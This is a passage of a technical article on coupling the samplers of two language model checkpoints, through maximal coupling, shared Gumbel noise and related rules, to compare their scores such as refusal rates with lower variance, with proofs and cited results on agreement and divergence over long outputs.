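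If the cost is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, the average cost is just the probability that the tokens differ. Its minimum is TV, and maximal coupling attains it. Sun, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *SpecTr*, use this to show that the acceptance rule of speculative decoding is the best possible for a single proposed token. (Their equation for the minimum cost prints the maximum agreement, Σ min(A(i), B(i)), in place of 1 minus that sum.)

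The 0/1 cost has a simple solution, but a general cost may need a solver. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the programme has 2.5 billion variables at every position. If each sampler truncates to the 40 most likely tokens, as LaMDA's did in the measurements above, at most 1,600 variables remain.

Many natural costs are distances, so pairing a token with itself has zero cost and the triangle inequality c(k, j) ≤ c(k, i) + c(i, j) holds. For any such cost, at least one optimal coupling is also maximal. If a coupling matches token i with itself less often than it could, it must sometimes pair A's i with another token j, and sometimes pair another token k with B's i. Moving a little probability from those two pairings to (i, i) and (k, j) leaves both models' token probabilities unchanged and, by the inequality, cannot raise the cost. Choosing a distance as the cost therefore affects only how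 the leftover probability is paired.

### Costs based on meaning and on the final score

One such cost is distance in meaning. Language models represent tokens as vectors, so c(i, j) can be the distance between the vectors for i and j. The lowest achievable average cost is then the Wasserstein distance between A and B. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) explains this for distances in general.

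Suppose A has leftover probability 0.1 on each of "Sorry" and "Sure", and B has 0.1 on each of "Unfortunately" and "Certainly". Sampling the leftovers independently would pair an apologetic opening with a willing one half the time. Transport would pair "Sorry" with "Unfortunately" and "Sure" with "Certainly", which makes it more likely that both outputs are refusals or that neither is. But similarity between tokens is only a rough guide to the score. After "I", for example, "can" and "can't" may have similar vectors but lead to opposite outcomes.

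A more direct cost uses the score itself. Let h_A(i) be the average final score of checkpoint A's output if its next token is i, and define h_B(j) in the same way for B. The cost is

c(i, j) = (h_A(i) − h_B(j))²

Every coupling gives h_A(X) − h_B(Y) the same average, so the coupling with the smallest average square also has the smallest variance. If the two checkpoints generate the rest of their outputs independently, the same coupling also minimises the variance of the difference in final scores, because the noise added by later tokens does not depend on how the program paired X with Y.

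But nobody knows h_A and h_B. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study the same quantity, the expected final score given the text so far, and call it the "oracle potential". They prove that knowing it exactly would allow an estimate with zero variance, and note that computing it is generally intractable. Its value before the first token is the average that the evaluator wants to estimate, so anyone who knew it would not need to sample.

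Realistically, the expected score can only be approximated, and the approximation may be rough. When Re and colleagues trained predictors of the expected score and used them to improve estimates of event probabilities, the variance fell by a median of 12% relative to an importance-sampling baseline. They were correcting the estimates for one model rather than linking two, so the figure doesn't show how much a coupling would reduce variance. Even a poor predictor wouldn't introduce bias, because both marginals stay correct whatever cost the programme minimises.

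### Agreement is not the same as low variance

Squared score difference is not a distance in the sense above. One change of 2 has a squared difference of 4, while two changes of 1 have squared differences that total 2, so going through an intermediate score can give a smaller total than going directly. As a result, the coupling with the lowest variance may pair different tokens where it could have paired identical ones.

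Suppose A gives tokens 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each, B gives tokens 2 and 3 probability 1/2 each, and the output ends after this token. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 1 and 2, as a grader might score compliance, partial compliance and refusal. A's average score is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, so the true difference, A minus B, is −1.

| Coupling | Equally likely pairs of tokens | Agreement | Variance of the difference |
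|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal | (2, 2) and (1, 3) | 50% | 1 |
| Independent | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 3) | 25% | 0.5 |
| Order-preserving | (1, 2) and (2, 3) | 0% | 0 |

Maximal coupling here gives twice the variance of independent sampling. It matches the two checkpoints on token 2, which is A's higher-scoring token and B's lower-scoring one, so A's lowest score is paired with B's highest. The scores are then perfectly negatively correlated. Under the order-preserving coupling, the checkpoints never draw the same token, but a single run gives the exact difference between their mean scores.

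The order-preserving coupling sorts each checkpoint's tokens by score and divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments in that order, each as long as its token's probability. The same random number then picks a segment for both checkpoints, which pairs high scores with high scores and low with low. No other coupling gives the score difference a lower variance. If A's scores x₁ ≤ x₂ and B's scores y₁ ≤ y₂ are paired as x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, swapping partners reduces the sum of the two squared differences by 2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁), which is never negative. With the cost based on expected final scores, sorting A's tokens by h_A and B's by h_B therefore solves the transport problem without a linear programme.

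Lorberbom and colleagues compared several couplings on small artificial distributions with numbered outcomes. When the score rose with the outcome's number, using one random number for both draws did as well as the linear-programming optimum. It cut the variance from 16.51 to 8.14 in one setting and from 2.73 to 0.60 in another. When scores did not follow the numbering, the same method had a variance of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for independent draws and 0.11 for the optimum. Sorting the outcomes by score first would have reached the optimum there too. Token numbers in a language model's vocabulary have no particular relation to refusals or correct answers, so the method is not guaranteed to reach the optimum without sorting.

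### Yes-or-no scores on one token

With scores of 0 and 1, maximal coupling can never do worse than independent sampling if the output is a single token and the program draws the leftovers independently.

Let p and q be the probabilities that checkpoints A and B succeed, meaning that they draw a token that scores 1. Let s be the overlap on successes, which is the sum of min(A(i), B(i)) over tokens that score 1, and let t be the same sum over tokens that score 0. Then s + t = 1 − TV. Both checkpoints succeed together either by sharing a successful token, with probability s, or by both drawing a success from their leftovers. A's leftovers contain p − s of success and B's contain q − s, out of a total of 1 − s − t on each side. The chance of a joint success is therefore

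J = s + (p − s)(q − s) / (1 − s − t)

Subtracting pq and putting everything over one denominator gives the covariance of the two scores:

c = [ s(1 − p)(1 − q) + t(pq − s) ] / (1 − s − t)

The second term in the numerator can be negative, so it is not obvious that the whole is positive. Assume p ≤ q, since the formula stays the same if the checkpoints swap places. The overlap on successes cannot exceed p, and the overlap on failures cannot exceed 1 − q. For fixed t the numerator is linear in s, and for fixed s it is linear in t, so its smallest value must occur at a corner of the allowed rectangle:

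| s | t | Numerator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p | 0 | p(1 − p)(1 − q) |
| 0 | 1 − q | pq(1 − q) |
| p | 1 − q | p(1 − q)(q − p) |

None of these is negative, so the covariance isn't either. The formula is undefined only when the two distributions are identical, because the denominator is then 0. In that case the tokens always match and the covariance is p(1 − p).

If token 1 in the example pair counts as a refusal and the other two tokens do not, then p = 0.5, q = 0.6, s = 0.5 and t = 0.4, so the covariance is 0.2. The variance of the difference falls from 0.49 to 0.09, the lowest value any coupling can reach with those refusal rates.

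Drawing the leftovers independently does not always minimize the variance, as the earlier example with two refusals and three answers shows. For 0/1 scores, an evaluator can always get the highest agreement and the lowest variance at once by using a maximal coupling that pairs leftover successes with each other as far as possible. The absolute difference between two such scores is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. The squared difference is therefore also an ordinary distance, and some optimal coupling is maximal.

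Single-token outputs are common in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is one letter. In longer outputs, a token usually changes the chance of success without determining the outcome, and the problem with intermediate scores can return. Suppose A is still evenly split between tokens 1 and 2, and B between tokens 2 and 3, but these are now the first tokens of longer outputs. Suppose also that, for both checkpoints, a refusal never follows token 1, follows token 2 half the time and always follows token 3. The refusal rate is then 25% for A and 75% for B.

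| Link on the first token | Rest of the output | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Independent | 0.375 |
| Maximal | Independent | 0.5 |
| Maximal | Identical whenever both start with token 2 | 0.25 |
| Order-preserving | Independent | 0.25 |

Matching the first token and then generating the rest separately is worse than not linking at all. If the program keeps the outputs identical after both models pick token 2, the variance is 0.25, the lowest possible for these refusal rates. A transport cost based only on expected final scores omits this advantage of matching a token, which is the chance to match the tokens that follow.

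### Several draws or several checkpoints

The transport programme extends to more than two draws. Sun and colleagues let a draft model propose k candidates for the same position and set the cost to 0 if the target's token is among them and 1 otherwise. The exact programme is usually too large to solve, because its number of variables is the vocabulary size raised to the power k + 1. *SpecHub* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reduces the exponent to k, which is still impractical for a full vocabulary. SpecTr's faster, approximate method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible acceptance probability. With eight drafts of eight tokens each, it made a PaLM 2 model 2.13 times as fast as ordinary generation, compared with 1.56 times for a single draft.

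*Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples* (Rowan, Phan and Khisti, 2025) later reported less striking results for SpecTr, using eight drafts on Qwen 2.5-7B. On grade-school mathematics problems, SpecTr raised the number of tokens per call to the large model from 4.18 to 4.78, but generation was only about 4% faster than with a single draft. This kind of coupling is even less useful for model comparison. An evaluator who draws k outputs from one checkpoint averages all their scores, so matching just one of them to the other checkpoint's output is not enough.

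When a developer compares three or more checkpoints at once, it may be impossible to couple every pair maximally, as Wen (2026) points out in *Fast A/B/n Testing*. For example, suppose the first checkpoint splits its probability evenly between tokens 1 and 2, the second between tokens 2 and 3, and the third between tokens 1 and 3. A maximal coupling of any two checkpoints alone makes them agree half the time, so coupling all three pairs maximally would require agreement probabilities that add up to 1.5. But no token is possible for all three checkpoints, so at most one pair can agree on any draw, and the sum cannot exceed 1.

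Wen solves this by choosing a set of pairs that connects all the checkpoints without forming a loop. Maximal couplings for those pairs can always coexist, because the program can draw one checkpoint's token and then work outwards, coupling each new checkpoint to a neighbour that already has a token. If every fine-tuned version is linked directly to the original checkpoint, each agrees with the original as often as possible, but two fine-tuned versions may agree less often than they could. Zhang and colleagues use this arrangement for complete outputs.

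## Linking models through shared random numbers

A shared-noise coupling lets the two checkpoints run separately, unlike a maximal coupling. The evaluator fixes a sampling rule that turns any distribution and some random numbers into a token. Each checkpoint applies the rule to its own distribution, using the same random numbers as the other. Each still samples correctly from its own distribution, without needing the other's probabilities.

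A developer can therefore generate checkpoint A's outputs today, save them with their seeds, and link next month's checkpoint to them without running A again. One set of random numbers can also link twenty checkpoints, with each run only once. But the checkpoints usually agree somewhat less often than under a maximal coupling. The size of the difference depends on the sampling rule, and three rules are in common use.

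### Gumbel-max sampling

Gumbel-max sampling gives every token in the vocabulary its own random number:

1. For each token i, draw uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). This noise has the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Checkpoint A picks the token with the largest value of log A(i) + gᵢ.
3. Checkpoint B picks the token with the largest value of log B(i) + gᵢ, using the same noise.

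For the example pair A = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and B = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), suppose the uniform numbers are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.20:

| Token | Noise | A's sum | B's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −2.09 | −2.37 |

Both checkpoints pick token 2. With noise of 0.80 on token 2, A would still pick it, but B would switch to token 1. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) point out in *Gumbel Substitution* that if no logit differs between the models by more than δ, the models can pick different tokens only when the two largest sums are within 2δ of each other.

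To see why the rule samples correctly, let Eᵢ = −log uᵢ. The token with the largest log A(i) + gᵢ is the one with the smallest Eᵢ / A(i). Eᵢ has an exponential distribution with rate 1, the standard model of a random waiting time, so Eᵢ / A(i) is an exponential waiting time with rate A(i). Among independent exponential waiting times, each is the shortest with probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates A(i) add up to 1, so token i has the shortest time with probability A(i). The shortest time is also exponential, with a rate equal to the total.

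### How often Gumbel draws agree

Daliri and colleagues use the same two facts to find the exact agreement probability. Both checkpoints pick token j if, for every other token i,

Eⱼ / A(j) < Eᵢ / A(i) and Eⱼ / B(j) < Eᵢ / B(i)

These two conditions combine into one:

Eⱼ < Eᵢ / mᵢⱼ, where mᵢⱼ = max( A(i)/A(j), B(i)/B(j) )

The right-hand side is a waiting time with rate mᵢⱼ. The shortest of these over all i ≠ j has a rate equal to their sum, and Eⱼ has rate 1, so Eⱼ is smaller than all of them with probability 1 / (1 + Σ mᵢⱼ). Since mⱼⱼ = 1, the 1 can go inside the sum. Adding up over the tokens that both checkpoints can produce gives

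Pr(X = Y) = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max( A(i)/A(j), B(i)/B(j) )

Lorberbom and colleagues had published the same probability for a single token in 2021. For the example pair:

| Token j | Inner sum | Both pick j | Under maximal coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.4 + 1 + 0.667 = 4.067 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 4 + 1.667 + 1 = 6.667 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Total | | 0.896 | 0.900 |

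Only token 2 has an agreement probability below the maximum possible, min(A(j), B(j)). The ratios B(i)/A(i) for the three tokens are 1.2, 0.83 and 0.75. For the token with the highest ratio, every maximum in the inner sum comes from A, so the sum equals 1/A(j). For the token with the lowest ratio, they all come from B, so the sum equals 1/B(j). Both tokens therefore reach min(A(j), B(j)), and only tokens with intermediate ratios can fall below it.

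With two possible tokens there are no intermediate ratios, so Gumbel-max sampling is maximal. If A gives the tokens probabilities p and 1 − p, and B gives them q and 1 − q, with p ≤ q, the formula becomes

1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p) + 1 / (1 + q/(1 − q)) = p + (1 − q) = 1 − TV

The same holds for a vocabulary of any size if the ratios take only two values. This happens when fine-tuning changes a single logit, because the softmax then rescales all the other probabilities by the same factor.

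In general, replacing each inner maximum by something larger gives a lower bound. If A(j) ≤ B(j), multiplying the top and bottom of token j's term by A(j) turns it into A(j) / Σᵢ max(A(i), B(i) × A(j)/B(j)), which is at least A(j) / Σᵢ max(A(i), B(i)). The case A(j) > B(j) is symmetric. Summing over j gives

Pr(X = Y) ≥ Σⱼ min(A(j), B(j)) / Σᵢ max(A(i), B(i)) = (1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

For the example pair, this bound is 0.818, well below the actual 0.896. When TV is small, the bound implies that Gumbel draws disagree at most about twice as often as maximally coupled ones.

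### Inverse-transform sampling

Inverse-transform sampling divides the line from 0 to 1 into token segments, like the order-preserving coupling, but in a fixed order such as that of the vocabulary. It needs only one random number per position, and the checkpoints agree when that number falls where their segments for the same token overlap:

| Token | A's segment | B's segment | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
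| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.15 |

The agreement probability is 0.85. B's longer segment for token 1 shifts its segment for token 2 to the right, which reduces the overlap with A's segment for token 2. In the order 2, 1, 3, B's segment for token 1 extends past A's on both sides, and the overlaps are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.15, which add up to 0.90, the maximum for this pair.

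With two tokens, the order makes no difference, and a single shared number gives maximal agreement. The survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) uses this construction for the two-outcome case. With a large vocabulary, small differences in probability can add up until a token's two segments no longer overlap. Suppose A is uniform over tokens 1 to 100 and B is uniform over tokens 2 to 101. Their TV is only 0.01, but B's segment for each token lies one place to the left of A's, so the checkpoints never pick the same token. With Gumbel-max sampling, they would agree with probability 99/101, about 98%.

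### Weighted MinHash

Weighted MinHash divides a line of length n, where n is the vocabulary size, into one cell of length 1 per token. In token j's cell, checkpoint A marks a stretch of length A(j) from the left edge, and checkpoint B marks a stretch of length B(j) from the same edge. The shared random numbers are uniform over the line. Each checkpoint goes through them in order until one lands in one of its marked stretches, then picks that cell's token.

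Consider the first number that lands in a stretch marked by at least one checkpoint. The total length of such stretches is Σ max(A(j), B(j)) = 1 + TV, and both checkpoints have marked a length of 1 − TV. With probability (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), then, both stop at once with the same token. Otherwise only the checkpoint with the larger probability for token j stops. The other continues with fresh numbers and still has probability min(A(j), B(j)) of picking j later. Together these give the exact agreement probability that Daliri and colleagues derive:

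Pr(X = Y) = [ 1 − TV + Σⱼ |A(j) − B(j)| × min(A(j), B(j)) ] / (1 + TV)

For the example pair, this is (0.9 + 0.07) / 1.1 = 0.882.

Daliri and colleagues also prove that Gumbel-max sampling agrees at least as often as Weighted MinHash for every pair of distributions. The gap can be larger than in the example. For (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), Gumbel-max sampling reaches the maximum of 2/3, compared with 7/12 for Weighted MinHash. Weighted MinHash needs n random numbers on average, the same as Gumbel-max sampling, because a checkpoint's marked stretches have a total length of 1 on a line of length n.

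| Rule | Agreement on the example pair | Guaranteed for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal coupling | 0.900 | 1 − TV |
| Gumbel-max | 0.896 | (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) |
| Weighted MinHash | 0.882 | (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) |
| Inverse transform | 0.850 or 0.900 | none |
| Independent draws | 0.405 | none |

### The limit without communication

No shared-noise rule can guarantee an agreement probability above (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) for every pair of distributions. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues proved this for every TV between 0 and 1 in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (2016). Daliri and colleagues give a shorter proof for TVs of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

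It starts with the three checkpoints from the earlier example, each split evenly between a different two of three tokens, so that each pair has a TV of 1/2. The rule picks a checkpoint's token without knowing which other checkpoint the evaluator will compare it with, so any one set of random numbers determines all three tokens at once. As before, at most one pair can then agree, so the three agreement probabilities add up to at most 1. At least one of them is therefore no more than

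1/3 = (1 − 1/2) / (1 + 1/2)

The maximum for that pair is 1/2. Lorberbom and colleagues also show that no shared-noise rule can reach the maximum for every pair, even with only three tokens.

For a TV of 1/d, the proof uses d + 1 tokens and d + 1 checkpoints, each uniform over all the tokens except a different one. The checkpoints can never all pick the same token, so at least two of them differ. Every other checkpoint must then differ from at least one of those two. At least d of the d(d + 1)/2 pairs therefore disagree on every draw, and some pair agrees with probability at most

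1 − 2/(d + 1) = (1 − 1/d) / (1 + 1/d)

This limit applies to the worst pair at a given TV, and a specialised rule can beat the usual ones on particular pairs. Bavarian and colleagues describe a rule, due to Ronald Rivest, for two checkpoints that are each uniform over m tokens and share exactly one token. It raises agreement from 1/(2m − 1) to at least 1/m, though checkpoints that differ so much are poor candidates for linking. At the other extreme, where each checkpoint has just one token that the other lacks, Bavarian and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on the usual agreement for every such pair.

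### Agreement between real models

Daliri and colleagues tested the two rules on Google's Gemma 2 models. For each of several queries, they generated 32 tokens of a response and recorded the next-token distributions of the 27-billion and 2-billion-parameter models at each position. They then sampled from each pair of distributions 20,000 times with different seeds. At every position, Gumbel-max sampling gave both models the same token more often than Weighted MinHash did. The agreement rates of both rules were usually higher than (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) and often close to the maximum of 1 − TV.

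A second test used the 9-billion and 2-billion-parameter models as draft models for the 27-billion one in speculative decoding. With the standard method, which couples the tokens maximally, the large model's answer to the same question changed with the draft model. With shared Gumbel noise, the large model gave the same answer every time. This demonstrates on a small scale that a model's output under shared noise depends only on its own probabilities and the noise, which lets an evaluator reuse stored runs.

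Rowan and colleagues found that shared Gumbel noise gives only slightly less agreement than maximal coupling. With a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model for Qwen 2.5-7B, shared noise produced 4.16 tokens per call to the large model on grade-school mathematics, 3.69 on programming and 3.32 on general reasoning, compared with 4.18, 3.75 and 3.43 for maximal coupling. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) also reports similar performance for the two couplings in image generation.

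Fanucci and El Hassani provide the evidence closest to a comparison of checkpoints. They train a 9-billion-parameter model on text generated by other people's computers, and use shared noise to check that text. Differences in numerical precision make the two sides' distributions differ slightly. At positions where no token had a probability of 0.99 or more, they measured these rates:

| Source of the difference | TV | Disagreement, Gumbel-max | Disagreement, inverse transform |
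|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit output layer | 0.44% | 0.85% | 2.18% |
| 16-bit output layer | 1.22% | 1.55% | 3.73% |
| 8-bit weights | 3.18% | 3.88% | 8.06% |

Inverse-transform draws disagreed 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as Gumbel draws. Fanucci and El Hassani attribute this largely to the order of the vocabulary, which lets tiny changes in the probabilities of many unlikely tokens add up and shift the segments of the likely ones. The effect was largest on instruction-following prompts, where agreement under inverse transform was about 9 points lower than on mathematics and code. With Gumbel noise, this gap was about 0.2 points.

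They also compared checkpoints from the same training run. With no training steps between the two sides, agreement was 98.7% for Gumbel-max and 97.3% for inverse transform. It fell to 97.0% and 94.5% at four steps, and to 94.9% and 91.2% at eight. The learning rate was only 2 × 10⁻⁶, so a full round of fine-tuning could lower agreement much further. Both checkpoints also read the same preceding text at every position, which would not be true of two separately generated outputs after their first difference.

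### Counterfactual stability

Gumbel-max sampling has another useful property, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call counterfactual stability. Suppose a rule picks token i from the distribution P. With the same random numbers, a stable rule never picks another token j from a distribution Q if

Q(i) / P(i) ≥ Q(j) / P(j)

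In other words, the choice can move from i to j only if j has become more likely relative to i.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two tokens. P gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and Q gives them 0.7 and 0.3. If the rule picks "A" under P, it must also pick "A" under Q, because "A" is more likely relative to "B" under Q than under P. If it picks "B" under P, it may pick either token under Q.

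The proof for Gumbel-max sampling compares the sums for two tokens, i and j. If token i was chosen under P, log P(i) + gᵢ was at least as large as log P(j) + gⱼ. Moving from P to Q adds log(Q(i)/P(i)) to token i's sum and log(Q(j)/P(j)) to token j's. If the amount added for i is at least as large as the amount added for j, token j's sum still cannot exceed token i's.

Inverse-transform sampling is not stable. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, P = (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Any shared number between 0.25 and 0.5 selects token 2 under P and token 3 under Q, although token 2 is as likely as before and token 3 has become less likely. If tokens 3 and 4 swap places in the order, the same numbers select token 4 under Q, which has become more likely. Weighted MinHash isn't stable either. In the running example, if a number lands in A's stretch for token 2 but beyond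 B's, B draws again. It may then select token 3, which has lost even more probability relative to A than token 2 has.

Chatzi and colleagues tested whether stability matters in practice by having a model continue an altered version of its own text. They used Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B to answer 2,000 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. In each answer, they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. The model then regenerated everything after the change, using either the original noise or fresh noise. They measured similarity to the original by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length.

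Reusing the original Gumbel noise kept the new text closer to the old than drawing fresh noise did, for both models and at various temperatures. Inverse-transform sampling is an unstable rule, but reusing its random numbers on Llama 3 8B also gave closer texts than fresh noise did, though not as close as Gumbel-max sampling did.

The advantage of shared Gumbel noise persisted when the sampler kept only the most likely tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note that truncation removes the general guarantee of stability, because a token may drop out of the permitted set. Stability still holds between the truncated distributions, because sampling from them this way is ordinary Gumbel-max sampling.

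Reusing the same Gumbel noise across different prompts can make the answers resemble each other. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, do this deliberately and report gains of up to 10% on tests of consistency in meaning and style. This is a further reason to use fresh noise for each prompt when comparing models.

### Effect on the variance

An unstable rule can make a comparison noisier than independent sampling. If odd-numbered tokens are refusals, the two earlier checkpoints, A (uniform over tokens 1 to 100) and B (uniform over tokens 2 to 101), each refuse half the time. Under inverse transform, B always picks the token after A's, so exactly one of them refuses on every run. The variance of the score difference is 1, twice the value for independent draws. With Gumbel noise, the tokens differ in only 2% of runs, so the variance is at most 0.02.

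For yes-or-no scores on a single token, shared Gumbel noise never increases the variance. Raising the noise on a correct token never lowers either checkpoint's score, and raising it on any other token never increases either score. Because both scores respond in the same direction to each independent random number, Harris's inequality implies that their covariance can't be negative. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the variance falls when there is one correct token and the two models are similar enough. The argument from Harris's inequality doesn't require similar models, and it allows any number of correct tokens.

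If token 2 is the only correct answer in the example pair, independent draws give a variance of 0.3975, shared Gumbel noise reduces it to 0.0557, and the lowest possible value is 0.0475.

This guarantee does not hold for scores with more than two levels. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, Gumbel noise gives a variance of 0.67 and maximal coupling gives 1, both more than the 0.5 from independent draws.

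### Stored outputs and many checkpoints

An evaluator who wants to link future checkpoints to today's outputs can save only the state of the random number generator at each position, as Chatzi and colleagues do, and regenerate the noise from it later. Saving the noise itself would mean storing 100 million Gumbel values for a 1,000-token output from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary.

Even an output saved without its random numbers can be linked afterwards. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this by sampling noise that could have produced the observed text. Oberst and Sontag explain the step for a single choice. Suppose checkpoint A picked token i at some position:

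1. Draw the largest sum, M, from the standard Gumbel distribution. This is correct whichever token was chosen, because the size of the largest sum is independent of which token has it.
2. Set the noise on token i to M − log A(i).
3. For every other token j, draw log A(j) + gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution centred on log A(j), restricted to values below M, and subtract log A(j) to obtain the noise.

Checkpoint B then samples with the recovered noise. The evaluator needs A's probabilities at every position of the old text, but can compute them without generating new text. Over many runs, the pairs of outputs have the same distribution as if the checkpoints had shared noise from the start.

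Shared noise also couples every pair of checkpoints in the same way. Under Wen's arrangement, two identical fine-tuned versions could produce different tokens if each were maximally coupled to the original with its own random numbers. With shared Gumbel noise, identical versions always produce the same token, and any other two versions agree with probability at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). *Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables* (2019) similarly proves that general collections of random variables can be coupled all at once so that any two differ with probability comparable to their TV.

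## How agreement falls as outputs get longer

Two checkpoints that pick the same token 99% of the time may still rarely write the same answer, because two answers match only if every token does. The simplest way to link complete outputs is to repeat the single-token algorithm at every position:

1. Give both checkpoints the same prompt.
2. Compute A's next-token distribution from A's text so far, and B's from B's text so far.
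3. Draw the next pair of tokens from a maximal coupling of those two distributions, and add each token to its own text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both outputs end.

In this tokenwise maximal coupling, each token has the correct distribution given its own checkpoint's earlier text, so each complete output also has the correct distribution. Both checkpoints continue the same text until they first sample different tokens, after which they continue different texts and the complete outputs can no longer match.

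### The chance of no difference after n tokens

Suppose both outputs so far consist of the tokens x₁ … xₖ₋₁. The coupling gives both of them xₖ next with probability min(A(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁), B(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁)). The probability that both outputs begin with a particular text is the product of these minimums:

s(x₁ … xₙ) = Πₖ min( A(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁), B(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁) )

Adding this up over all texts of length n gives Sₙ, the probability that the outputs are still identical after n tokens. If the TV between the next-token distributions is e at every position, each step keeps a share 1 − e of the identical pairs, so

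Sₙ = (1 − e)ⁿ

Half the pairs have then split after about 0.69/e tokens:

| TV per token | Half the pairs have split after | Identical after 100 tokens | Identical after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 tokens | 0.003% | practically none |
| 0.01 | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% |

Shared Gumbel noise can roughly double the probability of disagreement at each token compared with a maximal coupling. At a total variation distance of 0.01, half the pairs of outputs may therefore have diverged after 35 tokens.

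Outputs can diverge quickly even when one model is a copy of the other with less precise weights. In *EfficientRollout*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) rounded a model's weights to 4 bits and used the result as the draft model in speculative decoding. From the number of tokens accepted in a row, they inferred that the full model accepted between 95.1% and 98.1% of the copy's tokens, depending on the model. If those rates applied at every position, half the pairs of outputs would diverge within about 14 to 36 tokens.

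### Why a constant rate is only a rough guide

In real text, the TV distance between two checkpoints varies from token to token. Many tokens are almost forced, such as the second half of a long word or the closing bracket of an expression. If both checkpoints give the same token a probability of at least 0.99, the TV distance at that position is at most 0.01. The distance can be much larger where several continuations are plausible, or where fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour, such as at the start of a refusal.

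Kim and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, although they compare stages of training rather than positions in a text. As training concentrated a model's probability on fewer tokens, the full model accepted the 4-bit copy's first proposed token more often. Across three models, the correlation between acceptance and entropy (how spread out a distribution is) was between −0.96 and −0.99.

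Uneven TV across the positions in a text makes little difference unless it is extreme. If 100 of 1,000 positions have a TV of 0.1 and the rest have a TV of 0, 0.003% of pairs stay identical, compared with 0.004% if every position has a TV of 0.01. But a single position with a TV of 0.5 halves the share of pairs that stay identical.

Differences between texts matter much more. Suppose half of all outputs are stock refusals with a TV of 0.0001 per token, and the other half are open-ended answers with a TV of 0.02. The average is about 0.01, so the constant-rate formula predicts that 36% of pairs are identical after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The true figures are 56% and 45%. After 100 tokens, most of the pairs that are still identical are refusals, so the chance that a pair splits at the next token has fallen from 1% to about 0.25%.

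An evaluator can avoid guessing a rate. Dividing and multiplying s by A's probability of the text turns the sum into an average over A's own outputs:

Sₙ = average over texts from A of Πₖ min(1, B(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁) / A(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁))

Checkpoint B only has to score texts that A has already written, which takes one pass through the network per text. A few hundred stored outputs would be enough to tell whether coupling the models token by token has any chance of producing identical answers.

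### No tokenwise coupling does better

Whether a better coupling could keep the outputs in agreement for longer depends on what information it may use. Eckstein and Pammer (2022), in *Computational Methods for Adapted Optimal Transport*, state the tokenwise condition as a form of independence in which a process's next step, given its own past, does not depend on the other process's past. They call a coupling bicausal if this holds in both directions. Shared Gumbel noise and inverse-transform sampling both satisfy the condition when every position gets fresh random numbers.

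*Pinsker's Inequality for Adapted Total Variation* (Beiglböck and Zona, 2025) proves that, of all tokenwise couplings, the maximal coupling makes complete outputs most likely to agree. *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (Acciaio, Hou and Pammer, 2025) independently proves the same result.

The proof builds up the text one token at a time. Take any tokenwise coupling, and let g(x₁ … xₖ) be the probability that both outputs begin with x₁ … xₖ. Once both checkpoints have written x₁ … xₖ₋₁, the next pair of tokens comes from some coupling of A's and B's next-token distributions. No coupling can produce xₖ on both sides with a probability above the smaller of the two. Therefore

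g(x₁ … xₖ) ≤ g(x₁ … xₖ₋₁) × min( A(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁), B(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁) )

Applying this from the first token to the last gives g ≤ s for every text. The tokenwise maximal coupling gives g = s for every text, so its total is the largest possible. The same argument works at every length, so this coupling is best for the first ten tokens as well as for the whole output. The total does not depend on how the coupling pairs the leftover probability or what it does after the first difference.

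The theorem shows that no tokenwise method can make agreement decline more slowly. It does not cover the variance of a score difference, which can depend on how the outputs continue after they first differ.

### What linking whole outputs could gain

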